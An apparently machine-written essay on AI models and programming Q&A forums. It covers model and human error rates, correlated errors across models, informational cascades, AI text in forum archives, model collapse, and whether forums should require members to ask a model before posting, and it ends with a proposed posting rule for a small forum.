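There is little evidence about how many errors real askers notice. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. In the original case, that rate would leave 39 errors private instead of 50. The participants knew they were judging answers, so they may have read more carefully than someone in a hurry to fix a program. But someone with a broken program finds out quickly if the fix doesn't work.

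### How often models and people are wrong

The best-known error rate for AI answers to forum questions comes from the same research. Kabir and colleagues gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They chose equal numbers of popular and obscure questions, and of old and new ones, so the sample doesn't represent what people typically ask. They also counted an answer as incorrect if it contained any error, even if its solution worked.

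That figure is out of date. Current models do far better on much harder questions, though the rate depends heavily on the model and the task. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five models, GLM 5.3, got 21. In *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which asks for derivations of published physics results, five models completely solved between 49% and 68% of the problems. The best model in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) solved 82.5% of a set of 63 hard programming-contest problems.

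Some published error rates are also too high because the tests contain mistakes. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. On three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, the reviewers blamed the test or its grading in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. One grading program rejected the answer P/(3√6) because the answer key gave the same quantity as √6P/18. After corrections, the model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

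That corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions, because the team removed flawed and ambiguous ones, which a forum can't do. Beginners often leave out the detail that decides the answer, as in Skeet's example of the random numbers, so models probably do worse on real forum questions than on cleaned-up tests. The physicists also reviewed only benchmark questions where every attempt had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any mistake the model shared with the answer key.

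People make mistakes too, including careful experts. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and the model's answers were right. Forum volunteers usually spend minutes on an answer, so they presumably make more mistakes than these physicists.

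The tick beside an accepted answer on Stack Overflow is weak evidence that it is the best one. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human evaluators chose the better of two answers to the same question without seeing which one the asker had accepted. They picked the accepted answer 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The askers may sometimes have been better judges, since they could try the answer.

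Answers also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched for answers with comments calling them "obsolete", "outdated" or similar. Of these, 44.1% were accepted answers. In 58.4%, the comment appeared within a day of the answer, so the advice was probably already out of date when posted. Only about a fifth of the obsolete answers were ever updated. Any member with enough reputation could have fixed the rest, but being able to correct a public page helps less if people rarely do it.

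At least the next reader could see the comment. The method also can't find obsolete answers that nobody complained about, just as a forum can't catch errors that nobody notices.

None of these studies gave current models and forum members the same questions and graded both sets of answers. That test would be much better evidence than my reading of the studies, but I think a strong current model's answer is probably more accurate than a typical forum answer when the question is complete and the subject is well documented. The advantage is much less certain for a weak model, a vague question or software released last month.

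### When several models make the same mistake

An asker who distrusts one model can ask two others and go with the majority. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the extra models are useless. Mistakes that several sources tend to make on the same questions are called correlated errors.

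Different AI models' errors partly overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

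One wrong option is usually more tempting than the others, so people would also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. The comparison with random choice therefore exaggerates how unusual the models are. Even so, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

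p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Across 15 models with downloadable weights, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The next table combines these correlations with invented error rates, assuming the first model accepts 10% of false claims.

| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Both accept the same false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
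| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

Switching to another company's model helps a little, but the gain disappears if that model is less accurate. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairs of models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method of reading the models' judgements, same-family pairs jointly accepted slightly fewer. These results come from classifiers that read a judgement from a model's internal activity, which ordinary users can't do, but errors in the models' written answers were similarly correlated overall.

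One of the physics problems adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which come from different companies, both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, so an asker who compared the two would have seen the same faulty method twice. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, solved every problem that any other model solved, so on this test a second opinion from a weaker model could not have corrected its wrong answers.

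Adding many more models doesn't remove the problem. Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 providers and counted the questions that all of them got wrong.

| Questions | Models | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Science, without answer options | Not all 67 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |

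The counts are small, and some of the mathematics questions may have faulty answer keys, as the physics tests did. But the two science rows use the same questions, so the subject doesn't explain the difference between them. When Chen removed the answer options, there were some science questions that no model could answer. With four options, at least one model out of dozens will often pick the right letter by luck. Forum questions have no options, so they resemble the harder version.

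Voting can even make the result worse. In 455 groups of three models, the majority answer on a harder test was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. Comparing models can help, provided that they are about equally good. When Chen combined different models of similar quality, they beat repeated answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average.

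Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each difficult science question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three-quarters of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model and was not told to reason step by step, but a smaller model that was told to do so was still wrong in 28% of such cases.

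On questions of judgement, people can also mistake agreement between models for agreement with experts. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose why students had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. The human judges could have been wrong, but someone who saw only the models' answers wouldn't know that the humans had disagreed with them.

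A contradiction is more informative than an agreement. An asker could give the model a claim in one chat and its opposite in another, such as that an ordinary random-number generator is safe for reset codes and that it is unsafe. If the model accepts both, one of its answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use this method to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two models share errors. The method misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are also the cases most likely to convince a beginner.

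### Why one more person's agreement may add nothing

People can copy each other's errors even when everyone reasons well. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people who decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees what the earlier people chose, but not why. An informational cascade begins when someone's best option is to follow the earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

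Suppose a forum member's own judgement is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a model is right 90% of the time. Before hearing either, both answers are equally likely, and the two make their mistakes independently. The model says yes and the member thinks no. The probability that the model is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

A member who thinks no when the model says yes has a 21% chance of being right, and so should side with the model. A member who thought yes from the start would also reply yes, so readers can't learn from the reply what the member originally thought. If 25 members each follow this sensible rule, all 25 will agree, and they will still be wrong 10% of the time. If all 25 had voted on their own judgement, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

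Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that when the person with the most accurate information decides first, everyone else follows. An AI-first norm puts the most accurate source first, at least on questions where the model is better than most members.

A cascade that starts with a model can still be more accurate than one that starts without it. Without a model, a line of people who are each right 70% of the time also end up copying one another, usually after the first two agree. By the formula in the 1992 article, they settle on the wrong answer about 25% of the time. Starting with the model reduces that to 10%, but the group still does worse than it could if people shared what they each knew.

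A good forum thread lets people share evidence. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) contrast people who see only others' actions with people who also see others' private evidence. In the second case, evidence keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right answer. Unlike an upvote, which is only an action, a comment that says "I ran this on version 3 and it failed" is evidence, and it remains useful even if the writer finally sided with the model.

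Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little information. In the classic version, one piece of public evidence can be enough to make people use their own judgement again, even if it is slightly weaker than what each person has privately. A cascade that starts with a 90% reliable model is harder to break. In the invented example, one public report against the model from a member who is right 70% of the time wouldn't change the next person's decision, but two such reports would. After three, with none in the model's favour, readers should put the chance that it is wrong at 59%.

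The example also assumes that the 90% figure applies to the question being asked. If the model is only 60% reliable on a new piece of software, the member should trust their own judgement, which is now favoured by about 61% to 39%. Someone who uses the model's average reliability for every question will defer to it even where it is least reliable. The assumption that the member and the model judge independently is doubtful too, because a member who reads a fluent explanation before forming an opinion may no longer have a separate judgement to report. Writing down their own answer before asking the model would preserve that judgement.

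### AI text in the archive

A model's mistakes can stay in private chats or in threads where people agree with it. They can also enter a forum's archive in AI text that appears to be written by people. Many forums ban AI text but can't reliably detect it, so nobody knows how much of it the archives contain.

Answers from Stack Overflow's frequent askers became slightly more similar to a model's after ChatGPT's release, but *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* cautions that this is weak evidence about any individual answer. Two people can use the same technical language without copying, and a model's text may bear little resemblance to the original after someone edits it heavily.

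Copied answers make the archive less useful as a check on the model. Take another yes-or-no question, where the model and a forum answer are each right 90% of the time. If the two are independent, they are both wrong in only 1.2% of the cases where they agree. If people copied 30% of forum answers from the model (an invented figure), that would rise to 4.2%. The chance that an apparent confirmation from a person is wrong would more than triple, even though most forum answers would still be independent.

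An error in a model's private answer can become public even if nobody posts it to a forum. For example, a beginner may publish a website's code that uses an ordinary random number generator, rather than a secure one, to create password reset codes. A later model may then be trained on that code and many other copies of the same mistake, but on no thread in which an expert objected.

In a widely noted 2024 paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on human text, then trained each of several later generations on the previous one's output. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and the later models eventually produced repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when each generation kept a tenth of the original human text.

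Critics replied that the experiment's main setting was unrealistic, because each generation's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), added the new text to the old instead, and their models did not collapse. They also worked out a simple statistical case. When each generation replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. When the data accumulate, round n adds only 1/n² as much, and the sum

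1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … 

never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first round.

The second setting is closer to what happened to Stack Overflow, whose millions of older human answers still exist. AI companies can also select generated text before they train on it. *PHYRD*, for example, recently reported that training a mid-sized model on physics problems generated with reference solutions raised its score on another science test from 61% to 72%. Models have kept improving since 2024, so a general collapse looks unlikely.

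Answers people wrote before a library existed can't correct a model's mistakes about it. If a model gets a new library wrong, and most of what people publish about that library comes from the same model, the next model will have little accurate material to learn from. The library's documentation and tests that run the code would help, but a mistake that neither covers, such as a default setting that works but is insecure, could last longer.

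Models could also repair some of the archive. Few people update old answers, even after someone comments that they are obsolete, but a model could check thousands of them against current documentation. It would make mistakes, and it might mark a wrong answer correct if it had been trained on that answer. Still, when its answer differed from the accepted one, a person could run both, just as the physicists rechecked their own solutions when the model's results didn't match.

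## Should a community require members to ask a model first?

In October 2024 a Stack Exchange user noticed a diagram on the company's blog that seemed to show questions going to a model first, and to people only if the model failed, and asked whether this would become compulsory. Someone replied in the thread, *Is Stack Exchange planning to force users to ask their questions to* … (2024), that it would not. Members had already strongly opposed an earlier proposal to make people check ChatGPT before posting.

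### The argument for a requirement

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Answerers' time is scarce.
2. Models settle most routine questions.
3. Askers can tell when a model has failed, and they then post the question.
4. Nobody else loses anything when an asker settles a question privately.
5. So a forum should require its members to ask a model first.

Volunteers' time is clearly scarce on some forums, such as Ethereum Stack Exchange, where waits for answers grew even as the number of questions fell. But volunteers may also answer more when people ask more. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) found that on Stack Exchange sites that banned AI content, questions rose by 13% on average after the bans, while the number of answers per question stayed the same. Volunteers must therefore have written roughly 13% more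 answers. The share of questions with an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. If that is a relative fall, about 9% more questions than before still got an accepted answer in that time.

A ban on posting AI text is different from a requirement to ask a model first, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen if a forum adopted or dropped such a requirement. It does suggest that a forum that turns questions away may also lose some answers volunteers would have been happy to write.

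The assumption that models settle routine questions is much more plausible than it used to be. When a member of Physics Forums suggested advising people to try Google or ChatGPT before posting, others objected in *ChatGPT policy* that ChatGPT didn't understand science and was wrong too often. That objection is out of date for the best models, though it may still apply to weak models or to questions about software released last month.

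However, a requirement changes less as models get better, because most people who would benefit from asking a model already do so. Suppose a forum gets 100 questions a month and 80 of the askers have already tried a model. A rule can only affect the other 20. If they all obey and the model satisfies 70% of them, the forum gets 14 fewer questions, which saves 2 hours and 20 minutes at ten minutes each. If only 40 askers had tried a model, the same rule would remove 42 questions and save seven hours.

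Requiring members to ask a model first saves the most time in communities where few members already use one. These may well be communities such as gardening forums, where advice is hard to test and askers are least likely to notice a wrong answer. Askers on a programming forum notice more of the errors, but the rule saves less time there because most of them have already asked a model.

Askers can't always tell when a model has failed, and an error they don't notice never leads to a post. Forum answers are sometimes wrong too, and a strong model may be wrong less often, which is a good reason for an individual to use one. But a forum that requires a newcomer to ask a model takes some responsibility for the result, especially if the newcomer can't judge the model's instructions. In *Ask posters if they asked a LLM their question before posting*, one member pointed to a safer arrangement at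 Bluefin, one of the project's systems. Its developers were working on a bot trained on their own documentation, in a place where a person could step in if the bot told someone to delete their system.

The claim that nobody else loses anything is the weakest. Others lose almost nothing when the hundredth identical question goes unposted, but the first question about a new fault would have added to the archive and alerted the maintainers to the problem. An asker who has never seen the archive can't easily tell which kind of question they have. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* also notes that people value answers for coming from a person as well as for being correct, so a private answer from a model can leave the asker worse off too.

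The argument therefore supports telling people that a model might help, particularly newcomers who haven't thought of using one, but not refusing to answer people who haven't tried one.

### People who can't or won't use a model

A requirement to ask a model first burdens some members more than others. The best models cost money, and someone using a free or older one may get a worse answer and still meet the requirement. A model can help people who don't write English well, but it may be less reliable in their own language.

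Requiring members to ask a model first raises less of a privacy concern when they give it only what they were about to post publicly. But people usually remove names, passwords and company secrets from a public post, while someone who needs a model to find a fault may give it the whole program, and an employer may forbid that.

Other people object to AI on principle. One Universal Blue member would discourage its use altogether and recommended search engines without it. A forum could reasonably tell objectors that nobody is entitled to free help on their own terms, but they may include the people it most needs. Pang and colleagues speculate that the most active members of knowledge communities are more inclined to want strict rules on AI, or to reject it entirely, while less active members would let the platforms compete.

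Long-standing members also care about who makes the decision. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) examines reactions to Stack Overflow's AI announcements. The post about the partnership with OpenAI received a net score of −1,065. Members objected partly because the company had left them out of the discussions. The researchers recommend something like Wikipedia's "request for comment", in which editors debate a policy before it takes effect. Their close reading covered 81 posts by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, so it reflects the views of influential members rather than those of the average visitor.

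Nobody can check whether a member has asked a model. Members can falsely claim that they did, so a strict rule would delay only the honest ones. A site could make sure members ask by building the model into its posting form, but someone in a hurry can skip the answer without reading it.

Requiring newcomers to ask a model first could have the side benefit of helping a forum identify spammers. In *Learner Mode?*, a thread on the forum of Discourse, a forum software company, a member suggested making newcomers research their question with a model before they could post. The forum could then use the conversation to judge whether the newcomer was a spammer. That might work for a while, until spammers used a model to hold the conversation for them.

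A rule that members ask a model first would be no easier or harder to check than the old rule that they search first. Forums dealt with this by asking people to describe what they had found, which at least gave answerers something useful to read.

### AI Assist and help with drafting

Stack Overflow offers an optional AI tool that users can try before asking the community. The tool, AI Assist, launched on the main site in December 2025 (Stack Overflow, 2025). It first searches the Stack Exchange sites for existing answers and shows the best ones with credit to their writers. A model then checks those answers for completeness and generates any missing information. Users who are still stuck can ask the community.

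By the launch, more than 285,000 people had visited AI Assist. The company doesn't say how many of them would otherwise have posted a question, or how many went on to post one. Monthly questions on the site fell by 77% between December 2025 and September 2026, but they had already been falling steeply for three years, so AI Assist may have made no difference. The company could find out by showing the tool to a random half of visitors and counting the questions from each half.

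According to the announcement, people asked more about emerging technology on AI Assist than on the traditional site. This is worrying for the archive because those questions are the least likely to have old human answers, and public replies to them would be the most useful.

Other tools help people write a question instead of answering it. Stack Overflow's *A look under the hood* (2025) reports that the Staging Ground, where experienced members comment on newcomers' drafts, improved the questions people posted, but that it was slow and reviewers kept repeating the same comments. So the company built Question Assistant, which uses machine learning to predict whether a draft is missing a clear problem, the asker's attempts, details of the error, or a short program that reproduces it. Google's Gemini then suggests improvements, which the asker can ignore.

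Stack Overflow's *Question Assistant* (2025) reports two experiments with a control group. The company hoped reviewers would approve more drafts and do so faster, but neither measure improved significantly. Slightly more questions stayed open, and among those, 12% more received an answer or a score of at least two. The company called both experiments a success and gave the tool to everyone in March 2025. The 12% increase is encouraging, but the company chose to emphasise it after its original measures had not improved significantly, and the page gives no margin of error.

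People can give the same help. *We Don't Do That Here* describes a month-long programme that researchers ran on Stack Overflow before ChatGPT. The programme sent newcomers who were writing a question to a Help Room, where experienced mentors commented on their drafts. Newcomers otherwise learned the site's unwritten customs from downvotes.

### Bots that reply before people do

With Stack Overflow's Answer Assistant, the model replies after the question is public. *Answer Assistant* (2025) explains that each reply stays hidden until enough members have verified it and its score is positive. The reply then appears under the name "Answer Bot". According to DevClass, the first sites to try the tool included Arts and Crafts, Raspberry Pi and User Experience, and members needed only 50 reputation points to take part.

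This protects readers from unchecked answers but may not save experts time. They have to check an answer instead of writing one, which can take longer if the answer is long and the subject unfamiliar. One moderator who tested the bot found this, and expected it to make experts less keen to contribute. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so a new trial might go better.

University courses have tried similar bots on their discussion forums. In Harvard's introductory computer science course, a bot called the CS50 Duck replies to students' questions, and staff can endorse, amend or delete each reply. In the version on the course's own website, each student has ten "hearts", spends one per message and regains one every three minutes, which encourages them to think before asking again. Liu, Zenke and colleagues report in *Teaching CS50 with AI* that 73% of students in a mid-semester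 survey found the course's AI tools helpful or very helpful. The survey wasn't anonymous and had no comparison group.

A large mathematics class added an AI model to its forum in autumn 2025. By 25 November, 154 students had asked 569 questions, and they had "liked" 22.4% of the model's replies that staff had kept. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) found that the most common problem was a correct reply that didn't suit the student, because it was too complicated or answered a different interpretation of the question. A volunteer on a public forum could easily miss this problem because the mathematics is correct.

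*Oversight in Action* (Qiao, Denny and Giacaman, 2024) describes a forum tool at the University of Auckland that uses a model to draft replies, which the instructor decides whether to publish. The tool can also post a reply that looks like an anonymous student's. Students knew that a bot was on the forum but not which posts it had written. Disguising the bot's posts this way may encourage shy students to join in, but it would be a poor idea on a forum whose members come for human answers. The instructor said that the tool reduced the workload but struggled with complex questions that depended on context.

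Qiao and colleagues also summarise results from the University of California, Berkeley, where a bot gave hints on programming homework. Students posted less on the course forum and finished their homework faster, but instructors could see less of what students found difficult.

Forum posts have also fallen in courses that hadn't allowed models. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) gives counts for a second-level programming course, from which one can calculate rates per student.

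| Semester | Students | Forum posts per student | Office-hour visits per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 433 | 1.93 | not recorded |
| Autumn 2023 | 619 | 2.00 | not recorded |
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.73 | 4.68 |
| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 0.92 | 4.34 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.70 | 2.40 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 0.76 | 3.05 |

The course first allowed AI models in autumn 2025, after most of the decline had already happened. Students visited office hours more often that semester, but there was no control group, and the course also began letting students retake assessments, which gave them another reason to come.

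*When GenAI Arrived, Forum Participation Fell*, by Zahn, Hridi and colleagues, reports a similar drop in two other programming courses with 1,731 students. This comparison is also untidy, because the "before" period includes a semester when ChatGPT was already available and both courses changed forum software halfway through the "after" period. Still, students in all three courses seem to have made a habit of asking AI first before anyone allowed it, let alone required it.

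*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which measured learning rather than posts, found a benefit from AI that instructors had designed for their own courses. But 13 of 25 instructors described uneven or limited use, and one said that students ignored the AI unless it earned them bonus points or the class required it. So a requirement can get people to use a tool they would otherwise neglect, at least where a teacher grades them.

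In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 153 students in a proof-writing course got access to AI at randomly assigned times. Those with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework but did no better on the exam. Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score 3.02 points lower. Students with less confidence in their ability used the chatbot more, so part of that association may reflect which students needed help. A second tool gave feedback only after students had submitted their own attempt, and its use was not associated with lower scores.

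This modestly supports forums asking people to try a problem themselves before they ask anyone, including a model. Course forums are otherwise an imperfect guide to volunteer forums, because course forums have paid staff who can read every reply and know what the students have been taught.

### Keeping the filter at a lower cost

A forum could keep some of the time that models save without making everyone use them.

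| Proposal | Main benefit | Main difficulty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the model suggested and why it failed | Answerers don't repeat failed advice | Extra work for the asker, and nobody can check it | Untested |
| Send new or contested questions to people | The archive gains what it lacks | Someone has to recognise these questions | Untested |
| Exempt newcomers | They still meet members | More repeated questions | Untested, though mentors have helped with drafts |
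| Publish answers found privately | Others can find and correct them | Few people may bother, and some answers will be wrong | Untested |
| Give credit for checking and correcting | Rewards work that AI makes more necessary | Members may approve answers carelessly to earn points | Untested |

Besides saving time, describing a failed attempt can also help answerers judge how much the asker knows. A member of the Python forum pointed out in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* that AI-written code makes an asker look more skilled than they are, so people pitch their replies at the wrong level. One thread had gone badly because the code turned out to be nonsense. If the asker had said where the code came from, answerers could have started with the basics.

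*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* proposes sending stable, well-documented questions to a model or the archive, and new, fast-changing, disputed or experience-based ones to people. Kim and colleagues also suggest that sites reward members for corrections, counterexamples and first-hand tests, and perhaps show them what AI can already provide so that they can add to it. The team based these design ideas on its data about who asks and answers, but hasn't tested them.

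Routing questions by the model's own confidence works badly, because a model can be confidently wrong. A forum could instead send certain categories of questions straight to people, such as any question about a release from the last six months. This rule would send people some easy questions, but it would also catch some that the model would have answered confidently and wrongly.

People interviewed by Pang and colleagues suggested that members could get help from AI in private, then share checked answers with the community. AI Assist already lets users share their chats, but a shared chat is less useful than a forum page unless someone has tested the solution and others can find and correct it. A forum close to the minimum viable archive would gain the most from publishing answers but would have the fewest volunteers to check them.

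### A posting rule for a small forum

Take a forum for a small open-source library that scientists use to run simulations. It has eight regular answerers and gets about 60 questions a month. Its members could discuss and adopt a rule like this:

1. Before you post, try to find an answer. The manual, the archive, a search engine and a model all count, and you don't have to use a model.
2. Tell us in your own words what you tried and what happened. If a model suggested something that failed, one sentence is enough.
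3. You can skip both steps for your first three questions.
4. Post even if you already have an answer when the question is about a release from the last six months, or when a mistake would matter and you have no good way to test for it.
5. If you solved a problem that isn't in the archive, please post the problem and the solution, with the version you tested.

Answerers may ask once for missing details, but they don't close a question because the asker hasn't used a model.

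A beginner's first post says that the random numbers keep repeating, but includes no code. Nobody complains, because newcomers are exempt from asking a model first. A regular asks for the code, sees that several generators use the same seed, explains the fix and links to the old thread. A model could have done this faster. If ten newcomers a month each ask two such questions, and each question takes five minutes to answer, the exemption takes 100 minutes of the regulars' time, or about 12 minutes each if eight of them share the work. Regulars on a forum with thousands of newcomers wouldn't have time for this.

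An experienced user finds that the same seed gives different results in the version released last month. The user asks a model and gets the answer that the generator hasn't changed. The user then posts a one-sentence report of that answer, along with a six-line program that shows the difference. Nobody wastes time repeating the model's answer, and a maintainer finds a change that the release notes left out. The next person with the problem, or a model that searches the web, can find the thread.

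The third asker is an ecologist who simulates a fish population on four processors. The ecologist follows a model's advice to create one random number generator and reuse it, which was the right advice for the beginner. But the program gives each processor an identical copy of that generator, so all four produce the same numbers. The ecologist thinks there are 40,000 independent results when there are 10,000, each repeated four times. The average looks sensible, but the calculated margin of error is half what it should be, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of independent results.

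Requiring members only to ask a model doesn't help here, because the ecologist has already asked one and is satisfied with the answer. Under the fourth point of the rule, the ecologist should post anyway, because the results will be published and the program gives no sign of a fault. A regular member would probably ask whether the four output files are identical. But the ecologist may not realise that the fourth point applies, and then nobody in the community sees the error. A warning in the manual about using several processors might reach more people than the rule does.

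The forum could test the rule by showing it to a random half of the people who open the posting form. After three months it would have about 90 questions in each group. If 70% of questions normally get an answer, the difference in answer rates would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the trial could detect only a large effect. It would also miss anyone who read the rule and decided not to post. The forum would have to ask members for model answers they had accepted and have an expert check a sample to find errors like the ecologist's.
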